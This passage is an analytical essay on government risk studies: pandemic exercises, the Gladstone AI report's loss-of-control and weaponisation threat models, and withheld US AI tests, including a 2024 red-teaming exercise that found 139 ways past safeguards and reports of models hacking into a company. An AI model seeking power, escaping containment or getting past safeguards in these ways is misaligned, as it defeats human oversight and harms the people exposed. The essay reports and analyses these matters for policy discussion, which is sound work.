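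The public first learned of the draft in March 2020 from a New York Times story, which Pulse Uganda reprinted as *Before virus outbreak a cascade of warnings went unheeded*. The final version, from January 2020, carried an instruction to keep it in a locked container. HHS released all 73 pages unredacted that September in response to a freedom of information request. The leak had left less to protect by then, but the release suggests that officials never had much reason to restrict the report.

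HuffPost, summarising the Times, reported that the administration did little about many of the lessons. The White House replied that it had issued an order in September 2019 to improve influenza vaccines. Some delay is easy to excuse, since the final report appeared in the same month as the first confirmed American case and a mask factory takes more than five months to build, but deciding who is in charge takes less time. HHS was leading the response in March 2020 before the White House handed the lead to FEMA. In January 2022 the Government Accountability Office added HHS's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk government work, partly because roles had been unclear for over a decade.

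Events differed from the report in some respects. HHS thought a nationwide emergency declaration was unlikely, but President Trump issued one on 13 March. Participants had warned that emergency money could take two months or more to arrive after a request, but Congress approved $8.3 billion within two weeks of the White House's request. However, the White House did not make that request until five weeks after the first case.

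### Did publication make a difference?

| | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | SARS-like coronavirus | Influenza | Influenza |
| Deaths as a share of the population | About 9% | 0.3–0.6% | About 0.2% |
| Who could read it before 2020 | Anyone | Central government and some participants | Federal officials and participants |
| Time between the report and January 2020 | Seven years | Two and a half years | Three months, from the draft |
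| Recommendations | None, by design | 22 | Many, including a $10 billion fund |
| Known follow-up | A food law and an influenza plan | 8 of 22 complete by June 2020 | An order on influenza vaccines; no fund |

Publication alone is not enough to make a government act on a study. Germany's study was public for seven years and described the right kind of virus, yet the federal government could name very little that came of it. The confidential British report led to more traceable action, including a draft law that proved useful.

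The comparison can't show that publication makes no difference. Britain gave its recommendations to a board, whereas Germany had neither recommendations nor a board, and that may explain the result better than secrecy does. We also know more about Britain because an inquiry with legal powers collected the papers. Germany's parliament set up a commission on the pandemic only in 2025. Three countries with different health systems and constitutions are too few to separate these causes, and two of the three scenarios were about influenza. (Britain did run a small exercise on the coronavirus MERS in February 2016, called Alice, and did not release that report until 2021.)

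Death tolls do not settle the question either. By the end of June 2020 Germany had recorded about 9,000 deaths and Britain about 40,000, although Britain could point to more follow-up on its pandemic studies. Germany entered the pandemic with many more intensive care beds and a large network of laboratories, neither of which resulted from Modi-SARS.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that each government publish the findings of an exercise within three months and a plan of specific actions within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. This seems right, because an outsider who knows what officials promised can ask whether they did it. In a June 2025 list of updates, the UK government marked a related recommendation on regular public reports about preparedness as closed, but not the one on publishing the results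 of exercises.

### Why officials let warnings lie

One explanation is that no one was clearly responsible for acting on the studies. The German federal government left pandemic planning to the states, which had received the scenario but no instruction to act on it. In Washington, HHS was responsible for the problem but did not control the other departments or the money. A recommendation that begins "the federal government should" also gives no particular official a reason to act.

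Another reason is competition from more urgent work. British officials who moved from pandemic planning to Brexit were preparing for shortages of food and medicine that might be only weeks away, so the choice was understandable. Voters also encourage neglect of preparedness. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that Americans rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of later damage.

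Officials also receive many warnings that come to nothing. In July 2009 British planners published a worst case of 65,000 deaths from swine flu, and 457 people died. The worst case had never been a prediction, but the next frightening number understandably made less of an impression. In her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter found that American intelligence had signs of the Japanese attack, but among so many misleading ones that they became obvious only afterwards. People also remember warnings selectively in hindsight. Germany's report on Modi-SARS contained a second scenario, in which melting snow floods several of the country's great rivers at once, and hardly anyone has asked what officials did about that.

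This is a better excuse for not buying a billion masks than for not deciding who would be in charge, a decision that would help in almost any emergency. The excuse is also weaker when the same warning is repeated. According to the copy of the Times story kept by News Sniffer, the US government had examined a pandemic in depth three times in four years and had found likely shortcomings.

### Clarke's "fantasy documents"

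Lee Clarke, a sociologist who studied panic, offered a more cynical explanation in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He argued that some disaster plans are "fantasy documents", which organisations write for events they have no real experience of controlling. The plans serve mainly to persuade everyone, sometimes including the planners, that the danger is under control. Oil companies in Alaska, for example, had official plans for cleaning up an enormous spill before the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, though nobody had ever done it. Planners make these plans plausible by treating the unfamiliar disaster as a version of a familiar one.

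British pandemic planning is an example of this last point, since officials had assumed that an influenza plan would work for other diseases. An international index was also reassuring. In October 2019 it ranked the United States first and Britain second in the world for epidemic readiness.

But Clarke's idea explains plans better than it explains these three studies. Cygnus told the government that it couldn't cope, and the published German study said that medical care would collapse across the whole country, which a report written to reassure would not do. Clarke's idea could still apply in Britain and America, where secrecy kept the public reassured because people knew about the plans but not about the tests they had failed. It doesn't fit Germany, where the study was public.

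A plan can also be useful even if events turn out differently. Dozens of people from Connecticut's health department took part in Crimson Contagion, and Government Technology reported that many of them were leading the state's response to Covid-19 the following spring. They had already met some of the people they would need to call. Almost any plan that fails will look like a fantasy afterwards, so the label means little unless it can be applied beforehand. One way to do that is to check whether the organisation has funded what its plan assumes. American planners assumed that HHS would buy vaccines and protective equipment as soon as a dangerous virus appeared, and HHS's own officials wrote that it would need more than $10 billion in new money to do so.

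## The State Department's commissioned report on advanced AI

In 2021 Jeremie and Edouard Harris were looking for a US official whose job included the dangers of advanced AI. The brothers had founded a small firm, Gladstone AI, with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. At many of their early briefings, officials agreed the risks were significant but said another team was responsible, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Late that year they found an interested office in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which already dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

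In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report that would help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone, which had four staff, won the $250,000 contract. The department commissioned the work in November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gladstone had helped persuade the department that it needed the study. This is common in consulting and not improper, but it made the report unlikely to conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

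*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) drew on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, cloud computing companies, safety organisations and staff at "frontier labs", the companies building the most advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said that the team had also sought out sceptics and held workshops where government weapons experts tried to find flaws in the analysis. Gladstone delivered the 247-page report to the State Department on 26 February 2024 and published it two weeks later, on 11 March, so there is little basis for claiming it was suppressed.

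### Two dangers and a worst case

The first danger is weaponisation. Somebody could use an advanced AI system to design or carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, or to control swarms of robots. The second is loss of control, in which a system becomes so capable that it escapes every human effort to contain its effects. Weaponisation needs a human enemy and resembles threats that the bureau already understood. Loss of control doesn't need one, and the argument for it has more steps:

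1. The leading companies say they intend to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Harris and colleagues define as AI that outperforms humans in all economically and strategically relevant domains, by 2030 or earlier.
2. A capable system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off, so it may seek power without anyone having asked it to.
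3. Nobody knows how to make sure that such a system will do what its developers want.
4. The companies are racing each other, which leaves them little time to find out.

The evidence for the first step was the companies' public statements. The evidence for the second was theoretical, and included a 2019 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in certain simplified environments, the best strategy for most goals is one that keeps many options open. The proof is about an agent that pursues its goal perfectly, and a trained AI model may be nothing like that. The interviews mainly support the last two steps. One employee thought their lab's containment measures were too weak to stop an AGI from escaping, although the lab expected to build one fairly soon, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*. Another described a "lax approach to safety"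 that came from not wanting to slow down.

If all four steps hold, humans could face something more capable than themselves that doesn't share their aims. Harris and colleagues wrote that the most advanced systems could, in a worst case, "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species", as CNN reported. The qualifiers "could" and "worst case" are important because the argument describes a route to extinction without estimating how likely it is. TIME's headline left out the worst-case qualifier, but its first sentence included it, which was more careful than The Observer's coverage of the Pentagon's climate scenario.

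In his long commentary *On the Gladstone Report*, Mowshowitz (2024) shares most of the report's concerns but thinks it leaves out a second way humans could lose control of AI. Even if developers could make AI systems perfectly obedient, competition might push people to hand over one decision after another, because those who kept humans in charge would lose to those who didn't.

### "4% to 20%"

The authors also asked some technical staff at the labs to estimate the chance that AI would cause "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Krietzberg (2024), in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, found that very few people gave these estimates. One of the Harris brothers wrote on X that the team had asked only "5-10" people, that the 20% was something of an outlier, and that those working on the most advanced systems had given higher figures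 in every case.

The range came from at most one in twenty of the people the authors spoke to, and nobody has explained how the authors picked them. The pattern in the answers could mean that people who see the newest models know something alarming, or that the authors happened to ask the more worried ones, and a sample of ten is too small to tell which. The question was also vague. Mowshowitz pointed out that an election result might have global and irreversible effects, and that a catastrophe defined as a thousand deaths is very different from the end of humanity. The authors did warn that the estimates were informal and probably biased, and CNN reported the warning.

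Both figures are very high for one year. If the chance stayed at 4% a year, it would reach about 18% over five years. At 20% a year it would reach 67%, which is well into the top band of Britain's risk register. The lack of an obvious catastrophe of this kind in 2024 is only weak evidence against these figures, since even the highest estimate implied an 80% chance that none would occur. RAND declined to give any probability for AI in its study for the Department of Homeland Security later that year, which looks like a better choice than giving this estimate.

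### What the authors wanted done

Harris and colleagues arranged their proposals in five "lines of effort", beginning with measures a president could take alone and ending with treaties.

| Line of effort | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Interim safeguards, for the first one to three years | An observatory to track AI, emergency safety rules for developers, a task force to oversee them, and controls on exports of chips |
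| Preparedness | Training for officials, a list of warning signs, and contingency plans based on scenarios |
| Research | Public money for safety research, and technical standards |
| Law, from the fourth year | A licensing agency called the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with civil and criminal liability and emergency powers |
| International agreement | A treaty, an international AI agency to verify compliance, and joint control of the chip supply chain |

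The agency could suspend a developer's licence in an emergency or, at the extreme, halt development generally. Developers could sue for their losses if the order later proved unjustified. The report also recommended that government "urgently" consider banning developers from publishing the weights of powerful models, with jail as a possible penalty. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

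The most contested proposal was to limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model. A developer would need permission to train above one level, and training above a higher level would be illegal until somebody had shown that it was safe. Engineers measure training computation in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplications. Inspectors can measure computation more easily than dangerous abilities because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide.

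The report bases the levels on breakout time, an idea from nuclear arms control. For AI, this is how long an actor would need to train a system as good as the current best from scratch. The report's example aims for 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. An outside estimate put GPT-4's training at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Spread over 18 months, that is roughly 4.4 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 1,100 of the leading chips of 2024 running at 40% of their rated speed. Many companies had more chips than that and could train such a model faster, so a rule built on this target has to be strict. It also has to get stricter as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the necessary operations to a third, the same chips could train the model in six months.

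Mowshowitz agreed with the system of tiers but thought the example levels far too low.

| Tier | Treatment | Example in the Gladstone report | Mowshowitz's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Developers must test what the model can do | From 10^23 operations | From 10^24 |
| 3 | Licence and strict protection of the weights | From 10^24 | From 10^25 at the lowest, more likely 10^26 |
| 4 | Too risky to train for now | From 10^25 | From 10^27 at the lowest, more likely 10^28 |

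Under these numbers, GPT-4, which had been on sale for a year, would already have been illegal. (TIME described the example as a limit just above GPT-4, which doesn't fit the outside estimate.) Edouard Harris replied in the comments that every number was an illustration of how to calculate a threshold, not a recommendation, because any fixed figure would soon be out of date. The executive summary supports this, since it leaves regulators to set and revise the levels. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but answered that people will treat a number in a government-commissioned report as a proposal regardless of the surrounding text. The report's worst cases have the same problem.

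### The case against, and the replies

Readers could not check the testimony because Harris and colleagues named neither the employees nor their companies. Mowshowitz noted that the most alarming passages rested on about three people out of 200, who might have been the three most worried. Jeremie Harris told TIME that many of these sources believed they would lose their influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly. That is a good reason to withhold names, but the report could still have said how many of those asked thought their lab was unprepared without exposing anyone.

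In March the authors wrote that attempts to steal models would probably succeed, "if they have not already". By June Edouard Harris was telling The Washington Times (2024) that American work was "being stolen on a routine basis". He may have learned more in the meantime, but he published nothing that would let readers tell. Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously, which didn't settle whether any work had been stolen.

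Others attacked the science. Krietzberg quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, as saying that "there's no science in X risk" (the risk of human extinction). The remark dates from 2023, so it was aimed at the whole idea rather than this report. The authors conceded that there was no direct evidence that a future AGI would behave dangerously, but added that there was none that it would behave safely. They relied on theory guided by experiments with weaker systems, and admitted that this approach had "significant limitations".

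The lack of evidence on both sides is a weak argument by itself, since the same could be said of any untried machine. It is stronger here because the stakes differ, and a mistaken belief that the system is safe might be impossible to correct. Even so, the executive summary is thinly sourced. Of its 14 references, one is an academic paper, two are to different sections of the same earlier Gladstone document, and the other 11 are statements by people at AI companies or news stories about them. The full report has much longer notes, but Mowshowitz, who worked through the report and agreed with its conclusions, still thought it would not persuade an informed sceptic.

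Later events have supported the report more than they have supported some of its critics. David Bader, a data scientist whom Krietzberg interviewed, saw real threats in the report among the hype but thought AGI was "a long way off". By November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was describing "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. This supports the report's warning about cyber weapons more than its warning about loss of control, whose accuracy still depends on how future systems behave.

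Critics also had reasons to question the authors' motives. Gladstone sold briefings on AI to government, and its report recommended that government spend heavily on educating officials about AI. Beall left the firm to start a political fundraising group, Americans for AI Safety, which launched on the day the report came out. The brothers replied that they came from start-ups and fully sympathized with the industry. Gladstone did have an interest in selling briefings, but that would explain only the second of the report's five lines of effort. Beall's new job shows that he had strong views, which was already obvious from the report. The plan would have stopped the big AI companies from training their next models, which is harder to reconcile with the suspicion that such warnings serve those companies. Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the authors should have discussed how large firms can shape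 regulation to their advantage.

The Harrises expected the possible jail terms for releasing model weights to be unpopular. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, asked whether developers who share their models openly would just move to Europe. Edouard Harris told TIME that the team had looked hard for an alternative. Users can cheaply strip the safeguards from a model once they have its weights, and nobody can recall a model after release. Allen's and Harris's points are both right, and together they suggest that a national ban would achieve little without the international agreement that the report lists last. Mowshowitz couldn't find an explanation of why China would sign one.

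Some critics also complained that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and faked images. The authors answered that governments can deal with both in proportion to the threat. Little in the plan would have made the present harms worse, and liability for developers might have reduced some of them.

Supporters liked the report for being concrete. Krietzberg quoted Ed Newton-Rex, who runs a non-profit that certifies AI companies' training data, as calling it "extremely important" for urging government to act fast. Even Mowshowitz, who rejected the report's numbers, praised its plan for being detailed enough to argue with. Jeremie Harris stressed his team's "unprecedented level of access" to officials and companies. That access seems to have been unusual for a firm of four, but readers got only a few anonymous quotations from it. The campaign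 group Control AI was heartened to see the subject "taken seriously at the highest levels", though a contract from one bureau is weak evidence of that.

### What the State Department said, and what happened next

The report's first page carries the usual disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. A State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the work and stressed that it did not represent the US government's views. In June the department told The Washington Times that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might consult, and that people in the field disagreed about how urgent the risk was. Asked about the report, the White House pointed to President Biden's existing order on AI and urged Congress to legislate.

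None of this answered the bureau's original question of whether to add AI to its list. TIME asked the bureau what it had decided and got no reply. The bureau had wanted advice on a fairly small administrative matter, but the authors proposed a new agency, a criminal code and a treaty, none of which the State Department could have created by itself. The bureau may have made its decision without announcing it and been satisfied with the report it paid for.

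Allen correctly predicted that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs without some outside shock. Biden's order only required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That July the White House published an action plan for "winning the AI race", written by three officials, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. One was Marco Rubio, who was secretary of state but signed as national security adviser. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan removes regulations and supports open-source AI. Its position on weights and licensing is therefore nearly the opposite of what the Gladstone report, commissioned by Rubio's own department, had recommended. Both documents do, however, support evaluating models and assessing their risks to national security.

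By 2026 some of the report's ideas were under discussion again. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) described a week in June that brought a new executive order on AI security, a bipartisan draft bill, and a leading developer's blueprint for a national law. The blueprint would build on state laws such as California's SB 53 and strengthen the federal centre that evaluates advanced models. The strengthened centre would be roughly the observatory Gladstone proposed, without the power to refuse a licence. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports that bipartisan legislation also raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous systems, and that leading scientists called for a new international body. Both ideas resemble proposals in Gladstone's report, but many other people had also made them, and nothing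 shows that legislators got them from Gladstone. As of December 2026 there is no federal licensing agency, no legal ceiling on training and no ban on publishing weights.

After the report, Gladstone AI issued a guide to AI and national security for Congress in June 2024, with praise from a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security. In April 2025 the Harris brothers published a study of how a government project to build superintelligent AI could be kept secure from spies and under control. Beall's group had hoped AI safety legislation would pass by the end of 2024, but it didn't. In June 2025 Beall, by then at the AI Policy Network, a lobbying organisation, testified to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China.

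### Would the computation limits have worked?

Computation thresholds survived in a milder form in California's SB 53, which imposes transparency requirements on developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. Such a threshold works only if the most capable models also use the most computation, which was already doubtful by 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computation in its main phase of training than the weaker GPT-4.5, according to estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

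Better evidence came in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used under 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that some of those models advanced the frontier and some used far less than 10^26, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a story on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A law that applied only above 10^26 would have missed the models below that threshold, as would a ban at 10^27, the lowest level Mowshowitz considered realistic in 2024.

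Improvements in algorithms explain most of this. Suppose they cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. Between March 2024, when the Gladstone report appeared, and December 2026, the requirement would fall about twentyfold. A model trained with 10^26 operations in December 2026 could then do what would have taken 2 × 10^27 in March 2024. A threshold of 10^26 would have had to drop to about 5 × 10^24 to keep covering models of the same ability, and that is within the tier where the report's example required a licence.

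The low example numbers therefore look less extreme than they did in 2024. A threshold of 10^25 would probably have covered many of the Claude models that 10^26 missed. Anthropic has proposed 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, and McCandlish said the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because it trains more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some extra credit for supporting a rule that would burden it more than most rivals, although it is also advertising its efficiency, and outsiders can't check the totals. But Anthropic proposed oversight at 10^25, whereas the Gladstone example banned training above that level. That ban would have outlawed GPT-4, which did no catastrophic harm, and all better models.

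Harris and colleagues anticipated this problem. They wrote that improving algorithms might eventually make it impractical to control AI by limiting computation, and suggested that the new agency explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient. They conceded that this might hurt American companies and prove unworkable. Judging by Kaplan's figures, another difficulty is that a company can make such discoveries and never publish them. Readers commenting on Mowshowitz's post pointed out that a legal limit would also give every developer a strong reason to look for more efficient algorithms.

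In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers base agreed limits on a different measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first phase of its training. A lower score means better predictions. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared limits but objected that the second phase, in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems, can make a model much more capable without changing this score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for four of OpenAI's models, with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

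| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and audits by outsiders working inside the companies.

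Computation still has one advantage over tests of ability, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. A model can't be tested until it exists, and by then a company that has spent a fortune on training it will be reluctant to delete it. The Gladstone example used both kinds of trigger, since a model below the third tier moved up into it by scoring 70% on the MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice exam. That number became outdated even faster than the others, as models small enough to run on a good laptop were passing it within months of the report.

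## American tests of AI models that were not published

Unlike a scenario study such as Gladstone's, a test of an AI model measures only what the model does now, so an analyst must use judgement to turn the result into a threat assessment. In July 2026, American and British government testers had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The network had no active defenders, the attacker was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way in. An analyst would still have to estimate how well K3 would perform against a real hospital's network, who would use it for such an attack, and how much harm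 would follow.

Test results also go out of date faster than scenarios, because developers replace their models every few months. A three-month delay probably did little practical harm to Britain's ecosystem assessment, but a delay that long could take up much of the time when a test result is useful.

### The 139 failures of 2024

In October 2024 about 40 AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, red-teaming AI systems, which means trying to make them misbehave to find their weaknesses before an enemy does. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The targets included Meta's language model Llama, an avatar generator from Synthesia, a modelling platform called Anote and a security system from Robust Intelligence, which is now part of Cisco.

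The teams found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, a summary of an investigation by the magazine WIRED. Some systems disclosed personal data, and others gave guidance on cyberattacks or information about joining terrorist groups. The total suggests that failures were easy to find, but a failure rate would also depend on how many attempts the teams made.

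The exercise also tested NIST's own framework for the risks of generative AI, AI 600-1. The researchers used it to organise their attacks and reportedly found some of its categories too vaguely defined to be useful in practice.

NIST never published the resulting report. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the findings were withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication*, confirms that the group wrote a report on the vulnerabilities and that it never came out. The participant gives the date as January 2025 and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. The Decoder reported that NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, declined to comment.

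If the participant's date is right, the officials who first held the report back may still have been working for President Biden, who left office on 20 January. In that case, they would have been guessing what their successors would dislike. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden. One participant suspected political resistance to the subject of diversity, and another theory was that the government now cared more about weapons of mass destruction. These explanations all come from unnamed people and are not all consistent.

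The guess about the new administration was only partly right. Trump's action plan of July 2025 called for this kind of red-teaming, but it also called for NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, so a report organised around the old categories might well have been unwelcome.

NIST had a good reason to withhold the 139 working methods until the companies had repaired their systems, because an attacker could have used them. Company representatives attended the exercise, so repairs could have begun quickly. This reason doesn't justify withholding the number of failures or the general kinds of harm. It applies least to the criticism of the framework, since knowing that a category is vague doesn't help anyone break into a system. Businesses that used the framework to check their own products had a fair claim to that finding, and wanting to avoid a quarrel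 with a new administration doesn't justify keeping it from them.

If WIRED's sources are right about the motive, withholding that part of the report was suppression. An agency changing leadership can also let a draft lapse without anyone deciding to hide it. That explanation was more believable in January 2025 than in August, when WIRED published its story and NIST still had not released the report or given a reason.

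### An executive order and a separate instruction

The federal government's main testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of NIST that the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute. Developers let it test their models under voluntary agreements. NIST (2026) explained in May that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see a model's full capabilities, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI also published reviews of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, for example, found that the model was the most capable yet from a Chinese developer, though still behind the leading American ones.

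President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he had called off a signing in May, about three hours before the ceremony, after his former AI adviser David Sacks phoned to object. The draft would have let the government examine a model for 90 days before release, but the final order allows up to 30.

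The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring, with standard tests, how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Within the same period, they also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could offer such models for review. The head of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

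The order does not mention CAISI or its public reviews. Officials stopped the reviews through a separate instruction, which The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June from unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop issuing public reports while the executive order was being implemented. The order gave him a consulting role in the new tests but no role in deciding what CAISI could publish. The reported reason for the instruction was a growing fear that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing and share its results inside the government.

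The instruction came while CAISI's work was becoming less visible in other ways. In May the Commerce Department had removed, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the post. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

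### What an attacker could learn from a review

CAISI tests models with their safeguards off, so its results can describe abilities that no customer can use. If a report showed that one of these models was unusually good at breaking into a certain kind of software, spies would know which model to steal and other attackers would know where to look for flaws. Detailed tests would be even more useful to them. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that such tests could give malicious actors a roadmap for evaluating or improving their own systems. If CAISI published its results before a model's release, attackers might also learn of a weakness before defenders had fixed it.

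In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar break-ins by its own, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

Secrecy may also be necessary to keep developers cooperating. No law requires them to hand over unreleased models, and a company that expected the government to publish its models' failures might stop doing so. CAISI and everyone it advises would then know less. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI a week before the halt became known, which suggests that at least one company was not deterred by the centre's practice of publishing. But the reviews that critics of the halt have cited were of Chinese models, so they are a poor guide to how American companies would react to public criticism of their own.

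These arguments are much stronger for some parts of a review than for others.

| Part of a review | Use to an attacker | Who else has a reason to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Working methods of attack | High | The developer, and whoever must repair the affected software |
| Test questions and procedures | Considerable, and developers could train models to pass them | Other government testers |
| Overall scores | Small, mainly as a guide to which model to use or steal | Businesses, legislators and people who defend networks |
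| Findings on propaganda and censorship | None | Businesses and the public |
| Rules for choosing and reviewing models | Very small, apart from the exact threshold | Developers and legislators |

It is harder to decide whether to publish overall scores, because an attacker can learn something from them. But anyone can try out a model already on sale, and Britain's institute, UK AISI, publishes overall results from its own cyber tests. An American score would add little to what a capable attacker could already find out.

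Testers can also publish results but withhold the tests. In autumn 2026, Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that roughly 30 leading models got about half of the 600 questions right and that the best scored about 67%. Scale withheld the questions, partly because models score misleadingly well on tests they have seen before.

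### Exceptions to the halt

The assessment of Kimi K3 was published on 23 July, six weeks after news of the halt. Its publication shows that the halt was not complete, and fits rather poorly with the security reason for it. The assessment reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, and that it had taken over the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts. An American company can watch how customers use its system and cut them off, but Moonshot planned to let anyone download K3 a few days later.

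Publishing was still probably the right decision, because defenders needed to know about a model that nobody could withdraw. But the same argument supports publishing overall results for other models. It may have mattered that K3 performed well below its American rivals, a comfortable finding for the US government, or that Britain, a partner in the work, routinely publishes such results. We can't tell from one exception which of these explains the decision to publish.

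Trump's action plan directed CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote that, according to press reports, CAISI's latest evaluations no longer included such findings. Security can't explain the omission, because findings about censorship wouldn't help anyone attack infrastructure. However, CAISI may have stopped running these tests, in which case it would have no results to withhold. Khanna asked the Commerce Department whether it would test for such things in future.

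Ted Budd, a Republican senator, had already written to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June. He signed the letter alone, although later accounts refer to protests by senators. (A group of Democratic senators wrote separately in August, mainly about how the government decides to restrict access to models.) In his letter, Budd supported the NSA's work and accepted that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because its research helps outside researchers and steers businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. The administration could have met this modest request without releasing any methods of attack.

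### Has anything been suppressed?

CAISI has almost certainly completed reviews that it was forbidden to publish, though nobody outside the government has identified a specific one. Transformer reported, citing two sources, that the centre kept testing as before. Its staff also seem to have tested Anthropic's latest model days before the Commerce Department restricted access to it in June. Those results apparently had little influence on the decision, which took two of Anthropic's models off the market. Without even a summary of the results, legislators can't judge whether the evidence supported such a drastic step.

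Officials imposed the halt before most of the affected reviews existed, so they were not reacting to one unwelcome result. That makes the halt less suspicious than the Atomic Energy Commission's refusal to release its reactor update. It also means officials did not weigh the contents of each review before withholding it.

The halt was supposed to last until the executive order was implemented. The White House said in early August that it had completed the framework, so on the most natural reading the justification for the halt ended then. Officials could reply that the order tells agencies to "maintain" the classified tests as well as develop them, but then implementation would never end, and what they called a pause would be permanent.

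On 8 November the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* said the centre had stopped publishing its research. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and still had no permanent director. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics feared the White House would soften its findings.

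Describing the centre as silent was a little too broad, since the K3 assessment had appeared in July. On 24 November the centre also asked for public comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The guide covers how to measure how much AI helps its users, but doesn't include results for particular models. Nothing on record shows that the White House had lifted the instruction by early December 2026.

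Keeping methods of attack and detailed test procedures secret is ordinary and justified. Withholding the overall results is probably suppression, because businesses and legislators have a fair claim to them and the reported reason barely applies to them. The evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion, because the instruction is known only from unnamed sources and officials may have had a better reason than the one the press reported.

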